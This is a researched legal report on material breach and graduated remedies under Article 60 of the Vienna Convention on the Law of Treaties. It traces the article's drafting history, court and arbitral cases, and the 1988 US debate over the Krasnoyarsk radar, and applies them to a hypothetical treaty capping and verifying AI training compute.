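# Material breach and graduated remedies in agreements that depend on verification

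## What happens in law when a state breaks a treaty?

In international law, a material breach is a violation of a treaty serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end it. The rule is in Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code on how states make, interpret and leave treaties. It matters most where each party gives something up only because the others do the same, as in arms control. Agreements to limit or monitor the training of artificial intelligence would also depend on such an exchange, with the added difficulty that a violation could take place inside an ordinary-looking data centre, leave doubt about who was behind it, and finish before anyone had time to respond.

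A breach, material or not, is any failure to do what a treaty requires, and most breaches leave the treaty in force and unchanged. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, wrote the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, from which governments made the Convention. In its commentary to that text, the Commission agreed that even a very serious breach does not end a treaty by itself. Nor can a state end a treaty simply by alleging a violation and declaring the treaty over. Under Article 42 of the Convention, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only on a ground found in the treaty or in the Convention.

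This caution reflects two competing concerns. The International Law Commission recorded that some jurists wanted the injured party to be free to respond as it chose to any breach, because no higher authority enforces treaties. Others worried that a state would use a trivial or invented breach to escape a treaty it now found embarrassing. In many past cases, the state that threw off a treaty had quite different reasons for doing so, used the alleged violation as a pretext, and did not want to discuss the legal principles. The drafters kept the right to react but limited it to material breaches and required states to follow a procedure.

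### One broken promise, four responses

Suppose two states share a lake. Their treaty caps each fishing fleet at 100 boats, requires each government to send the other its monthly catch records, and lets either side leave on six months' notice. A separate treaty opens each state's ports to the other's boats. The first state then puts 140 boats on the water. The second state could respond in four different ways.

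- It might suspend the lake treaty. For the time being it need not keep to 100 boats, but the treaty still exists, and under Article 72 neither side may do anything that tends to obstruct its resumption, such as breaking up the office that compares the catch records.
- It might terminate the treaty. Under Article 70 both sides are then free of the cap for the future, though rights and obligations that had already arisen survive. If they later want a cap again, they have to negotiate a new one.
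- It might withdraw under the six-month clause. This takes no breach and no accusation, but the state must respect the cap until the notice runs out. With only two parties, one withdrawal leaves no treaty.
- It might take a countermeasure: keep the lake treaty fully in force and close its ports to the other state's boats, contrary to the ports treaty, until the fleet is back to 100. Closing the ports would ordinarily be unlawful. The earlier breach excuses it, provided the response is proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

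Suspension and termination release the injured state from its own promises. A countermeasure is a means of pressure, and the promises stay. The International Law Commission, which still used the older word "reprisals", treated the two as separate rights with separate sources. The right to suspend or terminate rests on the idea that nobody can hold a party to its side of a bargain while neglecting the other side. Whichever the injured state chooses, it keeps its claim to reparation for the harm done. (The detailed conditions for countermeasures belong with the other remedies that come before suspension.)

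If the treaty in the example had no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would rule out withdrawal unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Even then, the departing state would have to give twelve months' notice. A government that has signed a treaty with no exit clause will therefore look much harder for breaches by its partners.

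### Article 60, paragraph by paragraph

The first two paragraphs settle who may react to a material breach, and how. "Defaulting state" is the Vienna Convention's name for the violator.

| Who may react | What they may do | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to a bilateral treaty (paragraph 1) | Terminate, or suspend in whole or in part | The defaulting state |
| All the other parties, unanimously (paragraph 2(a)) | Terminate, or suspend in whole or in part | The defaulting state only, or everyone |
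| A party specially affected by the breach (paragraph 2(b)) | Suspend in whole or in part | The defaulting state only |
| Any party except the violator, where a material breach by one radically changes every party's position (paragraph 2(c)) | Suspend in whole or in part | Everyone |

Paragraph 1 covers the lake treaty. It lets the injured state "invoke the breach as a ground" for ending or suspending the treaty, a phrase the International Law Commission chose carefully. If the accused state denies the breach, or denies that it was material, the two states have a dispute and must follow the ordinary duty to settle it peacefully. Because the injured state may suspend the treaty "in whole or in part", the second state could suspend the cap on boats and keep the exchange of catch records, which it may need even more after the breach. Article 44 makes it much harder to end or suspend only part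 of a treaty on most other grounds.

If five states share the lake and one exceeds the cap, the other four can suspend the treaty or end it, even for everyone, but only if they agree unanimously. The violator has no vote, but a single ally among the four can block the decision. A state that is especially affected, such as the one whose shoreline the forty extra boats are fishing, may act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The International Law Commission reasoned that the other parties have their own interests in the treaty and that suspension normally gives the victim enough protection.

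Suspending a treaty only towards the state that broke it does not work for disarmament. A state that has promised several neighbours not to build a weapon cannot build it "towards" only one of them. If one neighbour arms, the state must either stay defenceless or break its word to all the rest. Governments pointed this out while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was still a draft, which is why Article 60 includes paragraph 2(c). Under that paragraph, any party other than the one in breach may suspend its own obligations towards everybody without the others' consent, but it cannot terminate the treaty alone. The paragraph applies only if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party with respect to its further performance. A state cannot meet that test merely by showing that a particular breach alarmed it.

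Paragraph 3 defines material breach, the term on which the rest depends. One kind is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, as when a government announces without legal ground that it no longer accepts any cap. The other is a failure to honour a clause "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's object or purpose, meaning what the treaty exists to achieve. On the lake, that is presumably to keep the fish from running out.

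The cap on boats is essential to that purpose. The catch records seem less clearly essential, since sending a monthly table does not itself protect fish. But the International Law Commission preferred the word "material" to "fundamental" so as not to exclude ancillary provisions that may have been the reason a government agreed to the treaty. A state that could never check the other's catch might not have signed. On this reasoning, obstructing verification can itself be a material breach, even if the obstructing state has kept to every limit.

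The Commission agreed unanimously that only a serious breach should give a state grounds to leave a treaty, but the test it wrote measures the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. Read literally, 101 boats violate the cap just as 140 do. In 1967 Ceylon complained to the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) has reprinted that comment. Ceylon had a point, and courts have since had to deal with the problem.

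Paragraph 4 leaves untouched any provision in the treaty itself that applies in the event of a breach, so states can agree on their own remedies. In the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)*, Anthony Aust (2006) counts Article 60 among the many rules that states may depart from by agreement. He calls the Convention's rules largely residual, meaning that they fill the gaps negotiators leave. The lake treaty could give a fleet up to ten boats over the cap thirty days to shrink (a "cure period"), and let the other side suspend only if the excess is larger or repeated. This is a simple case of graduated remedies, in which heavier responses require a graver violation, stronger evidence or continued refusal to comply. The drafters should also state whether the scheme replaces the rights in Article 60 or adds to them, because paragraph 4 does not settle that.

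Paragraph 5 makes an exception for treaties of a humanitarian character. A party may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions in these treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them.

### Notice, objection and the loss of the right

A state with a good claim under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention still cannot act on it at once. It must first notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons, under Articles 65 and 67. It must then allow at least three months for objections, "except in cases of special urgency", which the Convention does not define and for which it sets no shorter minimum. If nobody objects, the state may carry out the measure through a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The International Law Commission wanted this formality because leaders had been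 known to denounce treaties in speeches at moments of tension. Article 68 lets the state revoke the notice or instrument at any time before it takes effect, and the drafters kept this right broad to encourage states to reconsider.

However, an accused state will usually object. The parties must then seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within twelve months, Article 66 of the Vienna Convention allows any party to the dispute to request a conciliation commission of five. The Convention's Annex allows sixty days to appoint four conciliators, sixty more to appoint the chairman, and then twelve months for a report. These periods add up to about 28 months from the objection, or longer if a party fails to name its conciliators. The report is not binding, and a dispute about breach goes to the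 International Court of Justice under this procedure only if the parties agree.

Some members of the International Law Commission wanted compulsory judgment by the International Court of Justice, while others thought states would never accept it. The 1966 draft required only that parties seek a solution through the means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter. If they reached a deadlock, the commentary concluded, each government would have to assess the situation and act as good faith demands. Conciliation was added later, but it only postpones the deadlock. Meanwhile, Article 65 allows a state to carry out its proposed measure only if no party has objected. However, a state that has stopped performing without giving notice may still give it in answer to a party that demands performance or alleges a violation.

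Under Article 45, an injured state loses the right to invoke a breach if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty continues or behaves in a way that must be taken as acquiescence. The International Law Commission had in mind a government that learns of a breach, carries on as if nothing had happened, and raises it years later when it wants to leave the treaty for some other reason. The rule is fair, but it creates a problem for intelligence work. A government may keep quiet about a violation to protect the satellite or informant that revealed it, and its silence can later be treated as acquiescence. A private written protest that reserves its rights would be the obvious precaution. The rule does not apply to a state that is unaware of the facts, though it is open to argument whether a state with only a strong suspicion counts as "aware".

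### Whom these rules bind

The Convention had 105 parties in 2006, by Aust's count, and 118 in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* shows that Seychelles joined in May 2026. It also shows that the United States signed in April 1970 but has not ratified, and that China joined in September 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, on conciliation.

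Article 60 is relevant even to states outside the Convention, because they are still bound by customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. According to Aust, the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that the Convention's rules on termination for breach codified existing custom in many respects. In 1997 the court applied Articles 60 to 62 as generally reflecting custom in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, although the treaty at issue was older than the Convention's entry into force for either state. Governments outside the Convention also cite its articles in negotiations. Aust thinks it is now rather futile to ask whether each substantive provision counts as custom.

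The procedure is less firmly established. Aust himself cites a 2006 judgment, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, as a possible exception for Article 66. Reservations also limit how the rules apply between some states. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Denmark, Finland and Iceland do not consider themselves bound by the related substantive rules towards any state that has opted out of Article 66, so custom would govern their relations with China on this subject. Argentina and Belarus reject the part of Article 45 on acquiescence by conduct, which Belarus called contrary to established international practice.

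### The reference agreement

To apply these rules to AI, this report uses an example from Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI treaties. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation on the chips the treaty covers. A run above that amount is unlawful unless the state has declared it and the run is monitored. Both states could keep building larger models, but each would have warning of the other's. Daley acknowledges that he assumes, rather than shows, that both would want this.

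Daley does not specify the compute limit. This report's reference agreement sets it at 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The breach threshold is the separate level above which a violation of the agreement counts as material. Daley gives the two states a joint technical secretariat, which receives tamper-evident records of chip use and can ask for access to a site when something looks wrong. A demand for such access at short notice is called a challenge inspection. Each government would also watch the other with its national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence.

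Because only two states take part, paragraph 1 of Article 60 would govern a breach. It would apply as customary law, since the United States is outside the Convention. The duty to declare is plainly essential to a treaty about warning, and the drafters' reasoning about ancillary clauses implies that the duty to let the secretariat monitor is essential too. If more states joined, there would be a good argument that the agreement is the kind of treaty paragraph 2(c) describes, because no state can train a large model "towards" only one rival. Conciliation under Article 66 would not be available, because one party is outside the Convention and the other has opted out of that article. The agreement itself would therefore have to set any deadline and provide for any neutral body.

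The three-month wait is poorly suited to limits on AI training, because a prohibited run could finish well before it ends. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a round figure used for illustration, a hundred thousand of them running without interruption would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The exception for "special urgency" might cover such a case, but it is undefined, and the procedure it belongs to may not bind either side. Daley remarks that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

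All of this assumes that the injured state knows what happened. Verification, which means gathering information about compliance and judging it, involves three steps that people often confuse. One is detecting an event, such as a very large computation on a cluster of chips. Even detection can be uncertain. Daley recalls that during the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Another step is attribution, establishing who carried out the act and whether a state is legally responsible for it. A computation split among several firms or countries may leave clear traces at every site and still be hard to attribute to a government. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves questions of state responsibility to other rules.

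The remaining step is to decide whether the event was a violation. That depends on whether the chips were covered, whether the total across sites exceeded 10^26, and whether the run had been declared. It makes sense to ask whether a violation was material only after these questions are settled. Article 60 sets no standard of proof for any of them, and the International Law Commission expected claims under it to depend nearly always on facts that the parties could dispute. An accused state can admit that the computation took place but deny that it was responsible, or accept responsibility but insist that the run stayed below the limit. Either answer would be enough for an objection under Article 65.

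## How serious must a violation be to count as material?

Suppose one government in the reference agreement carried out an undeclared training run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, one per cent over the compute limit, and both governments accept the facts. On a literal reading of Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other government may suspend the agreement. Whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision violated, and the duty to declare is essential, so exceeding the limit by even a single FLOP would be enough.

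The jurists who drafted the article did not want this result, and for a time their draft contained words that would have prevented it.

### How the word "substantial" disappeared

The International Law Commission assigned each subject to a special rapporteur, a member who prepared drafts for the others to debate. In 1957 the rapporteur for treaties was the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who worried more about states inventing excuses to leave treaties than about violators going unpunished. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, summarised and revised his proposals in *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963). According to its summary, Fitzmaurice allowed a state to end a treaty only for a "fundamental" breach, one that went to the root of the relationship between the parties. The breach had to amount to a denial of the obligation. It also had to destroy the treaty's value to the other party,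 defeat its purposes, or justify concluding that the violator could not be trusted to carry out the treaty in future. A lesser breach might excuse the other party from an exactly corresponding duty, but the treaty would continue.

The reference to trust, a test that Article 60 does not contain, is especially relevant to agreements that depend on verification. A small violation may do little harm in itself, but if a state planned and concealed it, the other side has good reason to doubt everything else that state has declared.

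Waldock shared Fitzmaurice's general caution but thought he had set the standard rather high. He preferred the word "material", and his draft recognised three kinds of material breach. The first was repudiating the treaty, and the second was refusing to use a court or arbitration procedure that the treaty made compulsory. The third, and the main category, was a breach "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" an important provision. For this kind, the provision had to be important and the violation had to be substantial.

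Waldock identified the important provisions by looking at reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty while opting out of part of it. If the negotiators had prohibited reservations to a clause, they presumably regarded it as indispensable. If the treaty did not mention reservations, he asked whether failing to perform the clause was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

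Waldock acknowledged that this was imprecise. He quoted the nineteenth-century writer W. E. Hall, who had seen difficulties on both sides. If slight infractions release the other party, states that take their promises lightly gain an advantage. But any promise in a treaty may have been given partly in exchange for another, and one party cannot decide for the other which promises mattered. Hall thought it useless to try to restrain dishonest states, and that a legal test could at most help "a candid mind" reach a judgment.

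The Commission debated the draft on 4 June 1963, and several members doubted that even a fair-minded reader could apply it. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963), Herbert Briggs of the United States objected that almost any breach would be incompatible with fulfilling a treaty's object and purpose. If so, the distinction between material and other breaches would seem to disappear. The Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross denied that any objective criterion existed and said it was virtually impossible to tell which articles of a treaty on consular relations were material. Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq supported the distinction but called it entirely relative, since a rule might be very important to one party and much less so to another.

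Shabtai Rosenne of Israel raised the objection most relevant to the reference agreement. The Commission had already decided that states could not make reservations to a bilateral treaty. Waldock's test therefore gave no way to rank the provisions of such a treaty. Rosenne concluded that every provision of a bilateral treaty must be important to both sides, and that any breach would be material. For treaties with many parties, he did not see how an outside body could judge something as subjective as a provision's importance.

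Some of these members would have accepted a loose definition if the remedy had been milder. Briggs proposed letting the injured state suspend the treaty while a court decided whether the breach was material. Verdross offered the Commission a choice between deleting the word and allowing only suspension. The weakness they identified in the draft remains in Article 60. In a bilateral treaty, the same breach threshold applies to temporary suspension and permanent termination, even though a violation that justifies suspension may be much too small to justify termination.

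By 1966 the International Law Commission had dropped the reservations test, the express reference to compulsory arbitration and the word "substantial". It kept repudiation and the violation of an essential provision. In its commentary, the Commission still insisted that the breach must be "of a serious character", but it did not explain why it had removed the only words in the definition that required this.

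### Is a trivial violation enough?

A literal reading of Article 60 is defensible. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, drafting records can confirm a treaty's meaning, but they can determine it only if the text is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Supporters of the literal reading can say that the text is clear and that the Commission could write "substantial" when it wanted to. This reading also avoids disputes over how large a violation must be. The injured state would still have to give notice and deal with any objection before leaving the treaty.

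Mohammed Gomaa, in a 1996 book on suspending and terminating treaties for breach, argued that Article 60 requires no test of proportionality beyond the limits already built into it. If he is right, a state that establishes a material breach need not show that its response is proportionate to the harm. The definition of "material" then matters more, because little else in the article would prevent an excessive response to a small violation.

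Other lawyers require the violation itself to be serious. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of foreign relations law (1987), an influential summary of the law as American jurists understand it, accepts only a "significant" violation of an essential provision. Chatinakrob's *Material Breach and its Exception* (2018) also concludes that a trivial violation may not qualify. It cites Federica Paddeu and the treaty scholars Bruno Simma and Christian Tams in support. It also cites Waldock's 1963 draft, but that is weaker support than it appears, because the Commission later removed the words the argument depends on. The Commission's unanimous view that the breach must be serious is better evidence.

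The serious-breach reading is more sensible, and a tribunal would probably adopt it. Hardly any government would sign a treaty if it thought a clerical slip could release its rival. But "significant" sets no numerical threshold. It would exclude the single extra FLOP, and perhaps the one per cent excess if that came from a counting mistake. It is less clear whether it would cover a one per cent excess that a government had planned as a test of whether anyone was watching, because the violation would be small but what it revealed would be alarming.

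### Violations of inspection and reporting duties

The Commission chose the word "material" with ancillary provisions in mind. Waldock's example was a clause requiring the parties to arbitrate disputes. He argued that one party's refusal to arbitrate would undermine the basis on which the other had consented to the treaty.

Waldock's reasoning applies at least as strongly to inspection clauses, because inspection helps the parties discover that they have a dispute, which must happen before arbitration is useful. To show a material breach, the injured state would have to prove only that the other side had blocked a form of checking on which the agreement depended.

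The United Nations Security Council took a similar approach in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which declared Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations and referred in particular to its failure to cooperate with inspectors. The case is an analogy rather than a direct application of Article 60, because Iraq's duties came from the Council's own resolutions and the Council has powers that an ordinary treaty partner lacks.

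Waldock's explanation also differs somewhat from the text that governments adopted. Waldock referred to provisions that "a party" considered essential, while Article 60 refers to the object or purpose of the treaty, which the parties are supposed to share. A government that privately regarded inspections as vital may have trouble proving that they were essential to the treaty as a whole. Its position would be much stronger if it had said they were essential during the negotiations, or if the treaty identified the inspection clauses as essential.

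The missing word "substantial" matters even more for verification duties than for the main limits. Any verification system produces small lapses, such as a late declaration, an incomplete table or an inspector who waits a week for a visa. Under Waldock's draft, a late report would not have been a material breach because it did not amount to setting aside the duty to report, but locking inspectors out would have been. On a literal reading of Article 60, a state that reports late and a state that locks inspectors out have both violated an essential provision, so a government that wanted to leave the agreement would soon find a minor lapse to use as grounds.

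### What courts and arbitrators have required

In an early arbitration, the seriousness of a violation was judged by its effect. Peru and Chile had agreed in the Treaty of Ancón to hold a plebiscite on the future of a disputed territory. Peru later argued that Chile had prevented the vote and that this released Peru from its obligations. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, rejected the claim. According to Waldock, Coolidge held that Chile's administrative abuses would have to be serious enough to "frustrate the purpose of the agreement", and found that Peru had not shown that they were.

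The International Court of Justice dealt with a much graver case in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate that required it to promote the inhabitants' welfare. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966 on the ground that South Africa had failed to fulfil its obligations and had disavowed the mandate. The court upheld the decision. In the passage that Chatinakrob quotes, it described a right to end a relationship when one side has broken its obligations deliberately and repeatedly, in a way that "destroys the very object and purpose" of the arrangement. This description fits South Africa's conduct over many years, but it does not establish how much less serious a violation could be and still justify ending the relationship.

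Fitzmaurice, by then a judge of the court, dissented. According to Chatinakrob, he argued that denying that an obligation exists is different from repudiating it. The distinction matters because repudiation is the other form of material breach in Article 60. Simma and Tams, whom Chatinakrob cites, define repudiation broadly, as any means by which a party intends to free itself from its treaty obligations. On Fitzmaurice's view, a government would not repudiate the reference agreement merely by claiming that its training run falls outside it, even if that claim were wrong or insincere.

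In 1997 the court decided the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia then began building an alternative on its own territory that would divert most of the river into a canal. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, arguing partly that these works were a material breach. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October.

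The court held that Hungary had acted too early. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty when it diverted the water, not when it built the structures that made the diversion possible, so in May there was no breach for Hungary to invoke. The court added that Hungary had prejudiced its own right to terminate by abandoning the project first. It also held that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify termination under Article 60. A violation of another treaty or of general international law may justify countermeasures, but it does not allow the injured state to terminate the treaty.

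The holding on premature termination would be awkward for the reference agreement. A government might watch its rival assemble enough chips for a forbidden run, and be quite sure of their purpose, but have no right to terminate, because under the agreement the rival commits no violation until it starts a run that it should have declared. The negotiators could change this by making certain preparations unlawful in themselves, for instance by requiring each state to declare large clusters before switching them on.

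Hungary had also given only six days' notice. Chatinakrob takes the judgment to support the view that the Vienna Convention's notice procedure is customary law. The support is weaker than he suggests, because Hungary and Slovakia agreed on the point and the court only recorded their agreement.

The court came closest to considering a trivial violation in 2011. In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece had promised not to object if its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it objected to that country's admission to NATO. When North Macedonia sued, Greece argued, among other defences, that it was responding to material breaches by North Macedonia. The court found that Greece had proved only one breach, a North Macedonian army unit's display of a symbol prohibited by the accord, which had ended in 2004.

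The court held that this incident was not a material breach. It also found that Greece had not shown that its 2008 objection was a response to the symbol. A state relying on a breach must therefore be able to show that it was reacting to that breach, which is difficult if it discovers the legal argument several years later. The judgment is less helpful on the threshold, since the court did not explain whether the violation fell short because it was small or because the ban on the symbol was not essential. The result is therefore consistent with either reading of Article 60.

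The most direct discussion of how serious a breach must be came from an arbitral tribunal that Croatia and Slovenia had set up to settle their land and sea boundary. In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of the arbitrator chosen by Slovenia discussing the tribunal's confidential deliberations with a Slovenian official. Croatia announced that it would terminate the arbitration agreement for material breach. The arbitrators chosen by the two states resigned and were replaced.

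In its partial award of June 2016, the tribunal held that Slovenia had violated the agreement but that Croatia was not entitled to end it. In the tribunal's view, a breach justifies termination only if it defeats the treaty's object and purpose. The agreement's purpose was to settle the boundary, and a newly composed tribunal could still do that after reconsidering the disputed matters. Croatia took no further part and refused to accept the final award of 2017. In a passage of that award quoted by Chatinakrob, the tribunal restated its power to decide whether Croatia had validly proposed to end the agreement.

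This goes well beyond the text of Article 60. Few provisions, if any, are more essential to an arbitration than the one that keeps a party from secretly influencing an arbitrator, so Croatia had a strong case on a literal reading. The tribunal instead considered the consequences of the violation, including whether the parties could repair the damage. But it was also deciding whether it would continue to exist, so a sceptic may find its confidence in the repair less persuasive.

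The approach is attractive because it keeps a useful treaty alive after the violator or someone else has corrected the problem, but it gives little weight to lost trust. Croatia had reason to wonder what else had happened outside the recordings, and a new arbitrator could not fully answer that question. In a verification agreement, the same test would produce different results for violations that look alike at first. When a government turns inspectors away for a day, the harm may be repairable if it then admits them to an untouched site, but not if it has used the day to remove the records. A completed training run is even harder to undo, because it leaves a model that the state can copy.

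Of these claims, only the one against South Africa succeeded, and it concerned violations that were deliberate, prolonged and destructive of the whole arrangement. A state that wants to terminate a treaty over a small breach will find little support in these cases. But few such disputes reach court, and a government may act on its own view of the law without ever defending it before a judge.

### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

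India did something close to this in April 2025. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan, it also complained that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate.

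The Vienna Convention's nearest equivalent to "abeyance" is suspension. India did not present its decision as an orderly use of Article 60. India has never joined the Convention and Pakistan has not ratified it, so any right to suspend for breach would have to come from customary law.

India's accusation of terrorism would be hard to treat as a material breach under the reasoning in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros. Even if India could prove it, support for terrorism would violate other rules of international law, not the treaty's provisions on sharing the rivers. India might try to justify its action as a countermeasure, but it would then have to meet different conditions. The complaint about renegotiation does concern the treaty. However, the treaty remains in force until both governments agree to replace or end it, and it would be hard to show that refusing to discuss changes had defeated its purpose.

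A Court of Arbitration was already hearing a dispute under the treaty about Indian hydroelectric projects. In June 2025 the court ruled that it could continue despite India's decision. That August it issued an award on how the treaty limits the design of Indian plants on the western rivers, treating the treaty as binding on both states. The court did not decide in either ruling whether Pakistan had committed a material breach. India rejected both rulings, having long maintained that the court had no lawful basis.

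## How have governments decided whether to declare a material breach?

Governments usually make this decision in private, and outsiders see only the announcement. But in one case the US government has declassified much of the argument. On 6 July 1988 President Ronald Reagan's advisers spent 43 minutes discussing whether the Soviet Union had committed a material breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. They agreed that the radar was a serious violation but disagreed about whether to call it a "material breach", and Reagan decided against using the term. The Soviet Union later gave up the radar. In December 2018 the United States did use the term, about a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty that banned it came to an end.

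### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) limited US and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. A country that could stop such missiles might think it could attack first and escape retaliation, so both sides agreed to remain vulnerable. Neither could defend its whole territory or provide a base for such a defence. Each could protect two small areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area, and the parties later reduced the limit to one area each.

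A national defence also needs large radars to track incoming warheads and direct the interceptors. Both countries wanted similar radars to warn them of an attack, so the negotiators separated the two uses by location. Article VI(b) required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where it could detect incoming missiles but would be badly placed to help defend the interior. In *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two governments added a limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A radar's power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. The limit did not apply to radars at permitted defence sites or test ranges, early-warning radars that complied with Article VI, or radars used for space tracking or verification.

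According to the negotiating instructions in *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it lawful. The Americans replied that the antenna pointed at the horizon, as an early-warning radar's must, and that other Soviet radars were better suited to tracking satellites. The station also filled a large gap in the Soviet warning network.

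Some Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's "numerous explanations" about space.

The violation was therefore clear, but the reason for it was uncertain. William Webster, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviets had probably built inland because the proper site on the periphery was wasteland. US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the radar could also direct a missile defence. If Webster was right, the Soviet Union had broken an important rule to save trouble and money, and was not planning the nationwide missile defence that the rule was meant to prevent.

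### The argument in the Situation Room

Washington first raised the radar with Moscow in July 1983, and Reagan formally found it to be a violation in 1984. The treaty required a review by October 1988, and twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, urged Reagan to declare a material breach at that review. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* set out the legal tests for Reagan, quoting Article 60, the International Law Commission and the American Law Institute.

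Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, was the first to argue for a declaration. According to the *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* in Foreign Relations of the United States, he called the radar militarily central to the treaty and part of a recurring pattern of construction. He was sure that if Reagan did not act on this violation, no future president would. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to threaten a declaration at the review and let Reagan make one afterwards if the Soviets refused to remove the radar. Webster also considered the radar a material breach but declined to comment on policy.

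John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, and General Robert Herres, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought there were no legal grounds for declaring a material breach. The radar was unfinished and three or four years from operating. The Soviets had announced a halt to construction in October 1987, and the CIA saw no serious work at the site, where weather damage from the previous year had not been repaired. Herres argued that nobody could know the radar's characteristics until it was operating, and that one radar would add little to the Soviet ability to build a national defence.

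Supporters of a declaration answered that building the radar did harm even before it was switched on. Large radars take years to build, while interceptors can follow quickly. The Defense Department later estimated that the Soviets could deploy the first sites of one missile-defence system within about two months of breaking ground. By restricting the slowest component, the treaty gave each side years of notice before the other could have a national defence. Each year of work at Krasnoyarsk used up some of that notice. In a memorandum that Powell forwarded to Reagan, science adviser William Graham argued that the Soviets had completed over five years of construction and that no number of inspections could change that.

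The warning-time argument fits Article 60 better than the military one. Article 60 refers to the treaty's object and purpose, and Powell's briefing reported that all the agencies regarded the radar restrictions as essential because they provided warning. Herres was in effect asking whether the radar had changed the military balance yet. The sceptics could have made one argument from the treaty's text. Its definition of ABM components includes those under construction, but Article VI(b) only forbids a state to "deploy" an early-warning radar, and a half-built station is arguably not deployed. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reportedly saw no material breach because the radar was not operational. Taken literally, though, the textual argument would mean that there was no violation at all, which nobody at the meeting believed.

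The ABM Treaty restricted the slow preparatory work for a missile defence, so the United States could object years before any defence existed. Hungary's treaty on the Danube dams gave it no right to object at the preparatory stage.

Much of the meeting concerned how people would interpret a declaration. Max Kampelman, a State Department arms negotiator, described the term "material breach" as "magic words" that signalled an intention to withdraw. The United States had already called the radar a serious violation, which he thought allowed any response except suspending or leaving the treaty, and he understood that nobody wanted to leave. Whitehead added that the Soviets were better placed than the Americans to build defences quickly if the treaty collapsed.

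Edward Rowny, another arms control adviser, replied that the law allowed a state to suspend part of a treaty, so a declaration need not threaten the rest. Rowny was right about the law, but Kampelman was worried about how senators, allies and the Soviet government would react. Paul Nitze, who advised the president and secretary of state on arms control, feared that Moscow would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to tie up the United States for years. Nitze probably exaggerated the legal danger, since the United States had never ratified the Convention, but Webster also expected the Soviets to try to use the procedures this way.

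Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviets to a burglar who has committed a crime even if he climbs back out of the window. Meese first said that material breach was not a political issue, then that it was a political issue and not a legal one, and finally that it was "simply a matter of fact". The confusion is understandable, because declaring a material breach involves both a legal question (whether the breach is material) and a political choice (whether to announce it).

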